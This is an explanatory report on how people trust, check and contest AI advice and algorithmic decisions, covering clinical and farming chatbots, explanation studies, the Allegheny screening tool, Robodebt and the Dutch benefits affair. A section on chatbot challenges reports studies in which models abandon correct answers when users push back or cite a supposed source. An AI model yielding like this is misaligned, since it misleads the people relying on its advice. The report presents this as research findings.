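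Patients' satisfaction didn't differ between the two groups. Patients knew when they agreed to take part that AI might assist their clinician, but they never saw the tool and didn't know whether it was in use at their visit. Their satisfaction is therefore some evidence about the clinic but almost none about their trust in AI Consult.

### What fits a clinician's work

Clinicians in a richer health system also judge tools by whether they fit their work. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to emphasise technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output within their existing routines and what to do next. The clinicians valued a tool when it gave them new information that suited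 the case, and they tried systems themselves to learn how much to rely on them.

The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's errors or uncertainty. A hospital that adapts a tool to its patients and procedures may still leave staff unsure what to do when the tool is wrong. A sample of 16 people is enough to identify such concerns but not to show how common they are, and the study didn't measure whether anyone followed good advice more often.

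Community health workers may have a greater need for systems that fit local conditions, because they often have no formal clinical training and so are less able to catch a mistake. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record these workers' consultations in two districts of Rwanda and examine whether language models could improve referrals and treatment plans. This would test whether the advice could be useful, but finding out whether the workers trust it, or follow it when they should, would take another study.

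Kenya's public sector has also begun trials. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a system called AIFYA, under human supervision, in two public health facilities. Such trials matter because Penda is unrepresentative of most clinics in the region. It had electronic records, regular audits and staff who could coach their colleagues, yet its clinicians still complained of unreliable internet connections.

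### When local detail makes wrong advice persuasive

Familiar language and local detail might also do harm, because they make wrong advice as well as right advice more convincing. If the app names the farmer's district, describes the current rains and recommends a brand from her nearest shop, it will sound like someone who knows the area. A language model can produce such details without checking them. Even genuine local material can mislead, as with the Icelandic archive, whose articles were expert and local but more than a decade old.

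Suppose farmers follow 60% of an app's good advice and 30% of its bad advice when the advice is general and in English. The owner then adds Kikuyu and local place names, and the farmers follow 80% of the good advice and 50% of the bad. They trust the app more, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

But advice in Kikuyu is also easier to understand, so a farmer can compare it with the label on the bottle or with what she sees on the leaves. If she did, she might follow, say, 80% of the good advice and only 20% of the bad.

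The studies from Ghana and Kenya can't show which effect is stronger, because none varied the wording separately from the quality of the advice. An experiment could give farmers correct and incorrect recommendations, each in a general and a local version, and record which ones they would follow. The answer may well depend on whether farmers can check the local details.

In July 2026, a 67-year-old farmer named Wu lost 150 mu (10 hectares) of sesame near Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province, after following detailed advice from a chatbot app in his own language. A Litchi News reporter read Wu's conversation with the app for a report carried by the Phoenix news site, 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026). 百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the app as Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot.

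On July 10, the app gave Wu what it called a complete plan for spraying a hundred mu of sesame from the air against weeds and insects. One of the herbicides was fomesafen, which kills broad-leaved weeds in soybean fields, and sesame is also broad-leaved. Wu said the seedlings were failing by the next day and died faster than the weeds. When he confronted the app, it named fomesafen as the cause.

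Wu attributed his trust to his experience with the app, though the plan may also have been more convincing because it was specific to his crop and the size of the job. For more than a year he had asked the app when to spray and fertilise, and its answers had seemed sound. He had doubted it at first but gradually came to follow it completely. That is consistent with the studies of accuracy, but his experience hadn't covered herbicides for sesame, or at least hadn't exposed this mistake.

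Wu said a reminder to be careful would have prevented the loss. Small print at the top of the conversation did warn that AI output might contain errors and that users should verify it, but he had never noticed it. Like the disclaimer on New York's chatbot, the warning didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

The app's customer service said that the app had no knowledge base of its own and drew on public information from the internet. Checking a register of which herbicides suit which crops, like the one in Pezego, could have stopped the recommendation before Wu saw it. A person could also have stopped it. A nearby pesticide dealer told the reporter that fomesafen must not be used on sesame, and Anhui runs a telephone advice line for farmers. 百姓关注 reports that local agricultural stations there can also send a technician to look at the field.

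## Do explanations and the ability to correct outputs improve users' judgement?

Before he sprayed his sesame, Wu could have asked his chatbot why it recommended fomesafen. A good explanation might have exposed the mistake, but one that was merely fluent might have made him more confident in the plan. Designers often try to help people use AI advice better by explaining outputs or letting people change them. Both can make people more willing to use a system, but whether they help people tell good advice from bad depends largely on what those people already know or can find out.

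### Explanations and trust

AI systems can explain an output by highlighting the words that most affected it, giving reasons in ordinary sentences, or setting out a series of steps before answering. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the reader, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and useful if it helps the reader do something, such as make a better decision. Suppose an app recommends a spray to a farmer because advertisements for it were common in its training text, but the explanation it gives is that the spray works well on young larvae. That explanation is plausible and may be true, but it isn't faithful, and the farmer has no way to tell.

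People trust AI systems slightly more when the systems explain their outputs. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale in the paper's text. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. The analysis focused on AI that doesn't generate text.

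A correlation with trust can't show whether the trust was deserved. Experiments on appropriate reliance come closer, but their results conflict. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that measures such as explanations improved appropriate reliance, five found that they worsened it, and six reported no clear effect.

### When an explanation supports the wrong answer

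Many earlier studies seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much better than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were fake or genuine 51% of the time, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people with the AI's help were right about 75% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes.

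Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and others also saw an explanation.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

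The researchers wrote better explanations by hand, but these did not significantly improve accuracy. For the law school questions, they wrote a short argument for each option, including the wrong ones, much as a language model can argue for a wrong answer. They also showed people arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less with its uncertain recommendations, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. Even when they doubted the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves.

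The participants were online workers who learned after every question whether they had answered correctly. A farmer who rarely gets such feedback would have fewer chances to discover that a persuasive explanation had misled her.

### Reading the evidence instead

An explanation may matter less if people can easily read the evidence behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the model had used. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage.

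| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. In every group, people accepted correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, but overall they accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

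People did read less when they were given explanations. In the group without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Some people evidently relied on the explanation instead of reading all the evidence. This saves time if the explanation is accurate, but it also removes their best chance of noticing an error.

Even so, 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in the citation experiments rarely checked a source. The documents opened in the same page with one click, and participants had a set task and up to five minutes for each claim. A nurse with a queue of patients has less time, and a farmer may have no document she can read.

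Because every group could see the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved participants' decisions. The researchers also removed the names of the sources and told participants to consider the sources reasonably reliable. Some participants tried to guess a document's quality from its style and gave more credit to text with statistics, which is a weak reason to believe a claim.

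### What the model's confidence is and what people think it is

When a language model chooses between possible answers, it assigns each a probability. The probability of the chosen answer is a measure of the model's confidence, and usually gives some indication of whether the answer is likely to be wrong. Users normally see only the text of the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell from that text how likely an answer is to be right.

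In one study, 301 American participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The models' own confidence, expressed as probabilities, scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the participants' estimates scored only about 0.59 or 0.60. The explanations left out most of the information about correctness that the models' probabilities contained.

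People also overestimated how accurate the models were on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers wanted a wide range of model confidence and so included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% right, and somebody used to seeing it answer easier questions could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

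In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, but these didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their score for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence. If the farmer's app adds a paragraph about the life cycle of armyworm, she may feel surer of the recommendation without being better able to judge it.

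The researchers then simulated wording that matched the model's confidence. They kept only the responses in which a model said it was not sure when its confidence was low, somewhat sure when it was medium, and sure when it was high. With these responses, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because the simulation used responses already collected, nobody had the chance to learn that a system's wording was reliable. The models are also several generations old, and the questions had short answers, unlike a plan for spraying a field.

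When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants could tell which answers to doubt, but their own multiple-choice answers were no more accurate. They lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overruled the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases.

People taking the quiz had no way to stop and ask someone. A farmer whose app shows that a diagnosis is uncertain could call an extension officer, or choose a remedy that would do less harm if the diagnosis were wrong. Honest wording about uncertainty is more useful when people have those options.

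### Why a little control makes people readier to use a system

Another approach is to let people change the output. In 2018 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose between their own forecasts of students' test scores and an imperfect algorithm's. They were more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Allowing larger changes had little further effect, so people seem to have wanted some control over the result rather than a lot of control.

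Participants who could adjust the algorithm also made more accurate forecasts. But the algorithm forecast better than they did, and more of them used it, which would have raised their scores by itself. The gain therefore doesn't show that their adjustments improved the algorithm's forecasts.

Being able to correct an AI system's outputs can improve users' results even when their corrections add nothing, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an extension officer's own fertiliser estimates miss the right amount by an average of 12 kilograms. An app always misses by 8, half the time too high and half the time too low. The officer refuses to use the app until its owner adds a slider that can move each figure by 5 kilograms. If the officer always uses the slider but moves it the right way only half the time, half the figures will miss by 3 kilograms and half by 13, so the average miss is still 8.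 The slider has improved the officer's results by persuading the officer to use the app, but the adjustments haven't reduced the app's average miss, and they have made half its figures less accurate.

If the officer moved the slider the right way four times in five, the average error would fall to 5 kilograms. To do that, the officer would need to know something about the fields that was missing from the app's data. If the app had been less accurate than the officer, the slider could have led the officer to rely on worse advice. Participants in the 2018 experiments who could modify the forecasts were also more satisfied and more likely to believe that the algorithm was superior. The algorithm was superior in those experiments, but a slider might encourage the same belief about a poor app.

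*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) describes studies in which shop staff often made things worse by overriding automated prices or stock orders. But store managers could improve on the software when they considered something it ignored, such as the cost of handling goods in the shop.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a scoring tool since 2016, and a fault in its early months showed how they responded to wrong scores. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener recommends whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool produces a score from 1 to 20 using public records about the family, including its history with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services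 (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years because of serious safety problems. The original version also predicted further reports about the child and showed the higher of the two scores. If the removal score is 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

The fault caused the software to read some records as zero. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with those staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

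The staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they got the tool, but their choices moved closer to its scores. Among reports with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But the screeners didn't follow the tool blindly. They investigated 66% of the reports that it flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged only because of the fault. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited, they offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% of those in the second. The screeners had apparently noticed real problems that the displayed score understated.

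The nine-point difference for false flags is modest, and staff still investigated most of these families. Some of those investigations may have been right, because a false flag means only that the correct score was below 18, and the call may have given good reason for a visit. In their later, fuller analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that staff were slightly too ready to follow the tool when closing a report required a supervisor's approval, though they overrode it appropriately in most cases.

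Neither analysis can show that anyone noticed a wrong score, because a screener who read the file carefully and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. But the family benefits either way if the screener has another source of information.

The screeners could still see the correct records in the county's database while the tool was misreading them, and many had learned to assess reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that newer staff, trained with the score from the start, might not do as well. They also point out that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have revealed the error, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the original records, as explanations discouraged people from opening the documents in the fact-checking experiment.

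### What staff knew that the tool didn't

Statistical records can show that staff departed from a score but not why. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours at the county's office observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They found that staff drew on case details the tool didn't capture and on their own beliefs about what it could and couldn't do. Staff also felt organisational pressure over how they used it.

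Staff disagreed with the tool in some cases because it predicts what may happen over two years, while a screener has to decide whether today's report calls for a visit. A family could have a high score because of its history even though the new report describes nothing dangerous. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who considered a parent's time in prison ten years earlier irrelevant to the present.

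This knowledge isn't always a better guide than the score. An old prison sentence might predict harm across thousands of families even if it seems irrelevant to one of them. Kawakami and colleagues studied a single office and watched screeners make only seven recommendations with the tool, so their work shows how staff reasoned but not how often they were right.

Evidence on racial disparities gives some idea of the combined result. GroupLens reports that staff reduced the disparities that the tool's scores alone would have produced. Fogliato and colleagues agree, but found that introducing the tool had not changed disparities. A more recent analysis, Rittenhouse (2026), found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and White children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. The studies disagree about the tool's effect on staff, but none supports replacing staff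 with the score.

Smaller disparities don't prove that children are safer. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which giving child protection workers an algorithm's risk score improved outcomes for children. This could be because the workers chose different reports to investigate. The investigators who later visited the families don't appear to have used the score or changed how they worked. The score therefore seems to have helped when staff had to choose among many reports with limited information.

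### What makes it possible to disagree well

The quiz participants and the Allegheny screeners could both reject the AI's answer. The quiz participants usually didn't know enough to do better, while the screeners could draw on the call, the records and their experience of the work. Being able to override an AI helps users more when they have the information to judge its answers.

People also have to use what they know before the AI's answer shapes their thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to encourage this with 199 participants. One asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation.

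People who make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with. If an extension officer writes down "nutrient deficiency" and the app then suggests "armyworm", the officer has a reason to look at the leaves again. An officer who sees "armyworm" first may notice only the damage that fits that diagnosis.

Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An organisation that chose software by staff preference could therefore pick the version that reduced over-reliance least. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy demanding thought than to those who don't. The main result combined all three designs, so it doesn't show how much deciding first helps by itself. Fogliato and colleagues describe the wider evidence on asking people to decide first as mixed. When people have no relevant knowledge, deciding first only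 commits them to a guess.

Fogliato and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance on automated advice. If a clinic expects clinicians to see a patient every ten minutes, it can't count on them to reconsider each recommendation, even when the software prompts them to.

Staff also need the authority to disagree. In Allegheny County, screeners need a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report but not to investigate it. The county may have good reason, since failing to visit a child in danger could be much worse than an unnecessary visit. But unnecessary investigations harm families too, and the extra step makes it easier to accept a high score than to question it. An agency could reduce that pressure by asking screeners for a short written reason for either decision, and by making clear that it won't punish a well-argued disagreement.

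### Do chatbots hold a correct answer when people challenge it?

Unlike a risk score, a chatbot lets people question its advice directly. A farmer can type "Are you sure?" or tell it that her neighbour recommends something else. This helps only if the chatbot changes its wrong answers more readily than its right ones.

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged answers from ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to questions about mathematics and medicine. They argued for the right answer when the model was wrong and for a wrong answer when it was right. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases, to a correct answer in about 44% and to an incorrect one in about 15%. Challenges that cited a supposed source were the most likely to make a model abandon a correct answer.

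The helpful changes outnumbered the harmful ones, but the test made helpful changes easy by supplying the correct answer. A farmer who is merely uneasy about an answer can't supply the correct one. If she quotes a false claim from a pesticide seller's website, she may be using the kind of challenge that does the most damage.

Models can also keep an answer when they should change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that language models were less likely to change their earlier answer when it was visible to them. Yet the same models gave too much weight to advice that opposed their answer, compared with advice that supported it. A chatbot's response to a challenge may therefore depend on how the conversation presents its earlier answer, as well as on whether that answer is right.

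Misleading details in a question still change newer models' answers, as the 2026 medical tests by Afolabi and colleagues and the triage tests of ChatGPT Health showed. In both cases the model saw these details before it had answered, so the results don't show how well newer models keep to an answer they have already given when challenged.

When an app changes its answer after being challenged, the change can be a useful warning even if the new answer is no better. In an invented example, an app gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the farmer challenges all 100. The app changes 16 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrects 12 of the wrong ones. If she always accepts its final answer, she ends up with 76 right answers, four fewer than if she had not challenged it. But of the 72 answers that the app keeps, 64 are right, or 89%. She would do best to treat the other 28 as unsettled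 and ask somebody else. This would not help if the app changed its answers at random.

Asking a neutral question is safer than proposing an answer. A farmer who asks the app "Which crops does the label allow this product on?" is less likely to have their own assumption repeated back than one who asks "Surely this is safe on sesame?" The neutral question also produces an answer that the farmer can check against the label on the bottle.

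### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything, so people need some way to decide which advice to question. A simple rule compares what a check is likely to save with what it costs:

expected benefit = chance of an error × loss from the error × chance that the check catches it

Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, a mistake would cost the farmer $200, and a call to an adviser has an 80% chance of catching it in time. The expected benefit of calling is 0.1 × 0.8 × $200, or $16. If the call costs $5 in airtime and lost work, the expected gain is $11. The call would stop being worthwhile if the chance of an error fell below about 3%.

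By the same rule, a bad check can be worse than none. Suppose that whenever the app is right, the adviser has a 0.1 chance of talking the farmer out of its advice, and that this mistake also costs $200. The added expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × $200, or $18, which exceeds the $16 benefit even before the cost of the call. The quiz participants who overruled the model had this problem, and so does anyone who relies on a chatbot that abandons correct answers under pressure. A second app that draws on the same faulty list is a poor check for a different reason, since it has almost no chance of catching the mistake.

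Honest statements of uncertainty make checking cheaper. Suppose the app gives 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and marks 25 as uncertain. If eight of the ten mistakes are among those 25, each uncertain recommendation has a 32% chance of being wrong, and a call to the adviser about it has an expected benefit of about $51. For the other 75, the chance of an error is under 3% and the expected benefit of a call is about $4, less than the $5 it costs. Farmers who call only about the uncertain recommendations save $1,280 and spend $125 on calls. Calling about all 100 would save $1,600 but cost $500, leaving them $55 worse off than if they had called only about the uncertain ones. It would also give the adviser 75 more calls to answer, which matters where advisers are scarce.

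Nobody knows these probabilities exactly. Wu, who had come to trust his app completely, would probably have put the chance of an error very low. The possible loss is often easier to judge. Wu knew he was about to spray his whole crop at once, so even a small chance of a mistake would have justified calling the local agricultural station. He could also have tested the spray on a small strip first, since his seedlings were failing by the next day.

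A caseworker who spends an hour rereading a file has less time for other cases, while most of the benefit goes to the family, who would be harmed by a mistake. If caseworkers consider only their own workload and risks, they will check too little. The agency can correct for this by allowing time for checks, but the family has the strongest reason to want the mistake found, and may know facts that the caseworker doesn't and that aren't in the tool's data.

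## What happens when the people affected can contest a decision?

A family that knows why a risk score is wrong can use that knowledge only if someone is obliged to consider it. Contestability is the practical ability to challenge an output or decision and have it reconsidered. The farmer can delete her app if she distrusts it, but someone claiming a benefit usually can't choose another agency. A working appeal limits the harm a wrong decision can do, so the claimant has less need to trust the system.

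In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI. Under one of them, people affected by an algorithm must have an efficient process to challenge its "use or output". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed the 65 published responses to the proposal that mentioned appeals, remedies or similar ideas. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but agreed that it protects individuals and expected it to need the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Most of the responses came from academics and companies, so they provide little evidence of what benefit claimants want.

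People can challenge an AI system's output or the decision to use the system at all. A father who tells an agency "you have my income wrong" is disputing an output. If he says the agency shouldn't score families at all, he is disputing the use, and few appeal forms provide for that objection.

Contesting a decision differs from what computer scientists call recourse, which means being able to change the result by changing the facts it was based on. Software can list such changes, for instance by telling a refused borrower that he would qualify if he paid off one credit card. That helps if the refusal was correct, but if the lender has confused him with someone else, he needs a way to dispute the decision.

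### One refused claim, from letter to correction

Suppose a home carer applies for help with her rent. The agency's software estimates her income from payroll records. Her employer changed payroll companies, so the software counts her job twice and puts her monthly income at $3,600 instead of $1,800, which is over the $2,500 limit. A caseworker sees the figure and signs the refusal.

To contest a decision, the carer first has to learn that someone has made it and that software contributed to it. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US states using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions, explain them adequately or tell them how to appeal. The carer does get a letter, but it doesn't mention software. She would have been worse off if the software had sent her claim to a slow queue for fraud checks, because she would have received no letter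 and seen nothing she recognised as a decision.

Next she needs reasons. "Your income is above the limit" doesn't help, because she knows it isn't. If the letter gave the $3,600 figure, she would probably see at once that it was double her wage. Sometimes people can guess the reason. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with Lance Brown Eyes, who had a good idea why Facebook had suspended his account, since the company then had a "real name" policy. Someone with a high risk score rarely has a clue like that.

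The carer may also need to know how the agency's process works. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people contesting a decision need to know why the system was developed and used, as well as the reasons for the outcome. If the agency explained that its software matches jobs by the payroll company's name, the carer would understand how the mistake arose, and her union would learn that other people probably have the same problem.

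The agency then gives her 14 days to submit evidence. Her payslips show what she earned, but only her employer can confirm that the two payroll entries are for the same job. Many people don't get this far. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision to remove content or suspend an account. Many had received no instructions for appealing, and some never got a reply.

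A reviewer now has to look at the case, with enough time to check the payslips and the authority to overrule the software's figure and change the result. If the reviewer only opens the same screen and confirms that $3,600 exceeds $2,500, the carer has not had a real review. Review by the same organisation is also awkward because its interests may differ from those of the person appealing, as the legal scholar Margot Kaminski has pointed out.

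If the reviewer agrees with the carer, she still needs a remedy. Paying her from next month would leave her with the debts she ran up while waiting. Back payment would cover the missed rent, though perhaps not the late fees, and it would come too late if her landlord had already evicted her. An agency can reduce this harm by paying people while it considers their appeals, though it will have to recover some of the money later.

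Finally, the agency has to correct the system. If it changes only her file, it will refuse her colleagues next month for the same reason. It may also have passed the wrong figure to other departments, and correcting her file won't correct their records.

Each step depends on the one before it, so moderate failure rates compound quickly. If 80% of the wrongly refused claimants who reached each of the first five steps, from notice to remedy, got through it, only about 33% (0.8⁵) would get what the agency owed them.

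### Building the possibility of dispute into a system

An appeal comes after the harm has begun, so some researchers want designers to plan for disputes earlier. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) applies a framework by Kars Alfrink and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life. From earlier research, they drew five features that such systems should have: built-in safeguards, human control over automated decisions, explanations of the system's behaviour, a way to request human review, and tools that let affected people and outsiders inspect the system. The framework also includes six working practices, among them quality checks before and after launch and third-party oversight.

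Of these, a test before launch might have helped the carer most. Someone who had handled payroll could have told the designers that employers often change payroll companies.

The 2023 study applied the framework before anyone had validated it. Seventeen civil servants who worked with AI in a large European city were interviewed using a video of an imaginary camera car for scanning city streets. Questions came up in the interviews about who would represent the public when residents took part in design, and whether cities had enough capacity to develop and run such systems responsibly. A small local agency that buys its software will probably have even less capacity, and may not be able to change the software at all.

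### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right answer

Contesting a decision could affect how much people trust a system, how fairly they feel it treated them, and how many mistakes get corrected. Most experiments have measured only the first two.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 participants to consider a loan decision in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). They varied the explanations, the human oversight, the chance to contest the decision and how much was at stake. Explanations improved ratings of informational fairness (whether people get adequate information about a decision), and the ability to contest improved ratings of procedural fairness (how an organisation reaches the decision). The researchers found no evidence that human oversight improved either. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic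 Fairness* (2025) takes this as a sign that merely having a human overseer may not be enough to make a process seem fair.

Participants were judging a scenario, so none of them had lost a loan or gone through an appeal. The study shows that people like having the option to appeal, but it doesn't show that appeals work.

An earlier experiment, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020), tested several ways to appeal unfavourable decisions by social media moderators. None of them made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people disputed the particular decision, but they also objected to the purpose of moderating content, to automation and to the system's inconsistency.

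The two results are compatible. A loan applicant may expect a lender to follow rules, but the user quoted in the title of the social media study thought the company would do as it pleased. Someone who believes that has no reason to think an appeal form makes a system fairer. The appeals also raised problems that a reviewer couldn't fix. Restoring one post, for example, doesn't address an objection to software judging speech at all.

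The kind of human involvement seems to matter too. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and other colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result, and they considered human review with participation the fairest. A human overseer who only monitors the system gives the people affected no chance to take part, which might explain why oversight had no detectable effect in the loan study.

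People can see a procedure as fairer when they're able to appeal, even if the appeal can't change anything. In a 1990 experiment, the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had students work towards goals that an experimenter set. Some students gave their opinion before the experimenter decided, some gave it only after hearing the decision, when the goal was already fixed, and some never gave it. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say did.

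People reasonably value a hearing for its own sake, so an agency can't use satisfaction with its appeals as evidence that they correct errors. For example, two offices might each wrongly refuse 200 claims. The first has friendly phone staff who listen to every complaint and correct five of the mistakes. The second sends curt letters and corrects 120. Claimants might well rate the first office as fairer, although the second deserves more trust.

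Winning an appeal can lower trust for good reason. A carer may have assumed that an agency's figures were right until she found that it had wrongly doubled hers. If she now checks every letter, her trust is better calibrated than before, though a survey would record only that it had fallen.

### Robodebt: making people disprove a formula

Several of the steps failed at once in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare and to claim the money back.

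Robodebt, which didn't use AI in the modern sense, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while claiming benefits for the second half. The annual total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the formula would attribute A$13,000 of unreported income to the second half of the year, although every report was true.

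Averaging couldn't show what anyone had earned in a given fortnight, which determined their benefit. Officials had previously used such comparisons as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, a mismatch became a debt unless the person disproved it, often with payslips from years earlier. Some people no longer had them, and some had worked for employers that no longer existed. Others never saw the first letter because it went to an old address, and the system treated their failure to reply much like an admission.

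In 2021 a Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, found that under the Robodebt scheme the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

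People could appeal, and from 2017 some won when members of the welfare appeals tribunal ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The rulings were not public, and the department neither appealed them nor stopped using the method. Successful appeals changed only the appellants' own debts, while hundreds of thousands of other people kept paying. The government didn't stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a Federal Court case. A class action then led to refunds and compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

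### The Dutch benefits affair: a small error and a ruinous debt

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay large childcare benefits, mostly between 2005 and 2019. Many had made a minor mistake, such as leaving out a signature or failing to prove they had paid a small part of the bill themselves. The authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

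AI played a larger part here than in Robodebt, but it didn't cause most of the harm. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and had staff check the highest-scoring ones. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, found that the model used nationality as a risk factor and that staff weren't told why an application had scored high. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the model.

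The model's score could determine whose file an official opened, but officials and courts decided that one missing payment meant repaying everything. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents, without needing a model, because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud. A perfectly accurate model would have changed which parents faced the repayment rule, but those parents would still have had to repay everything over one missing payment.

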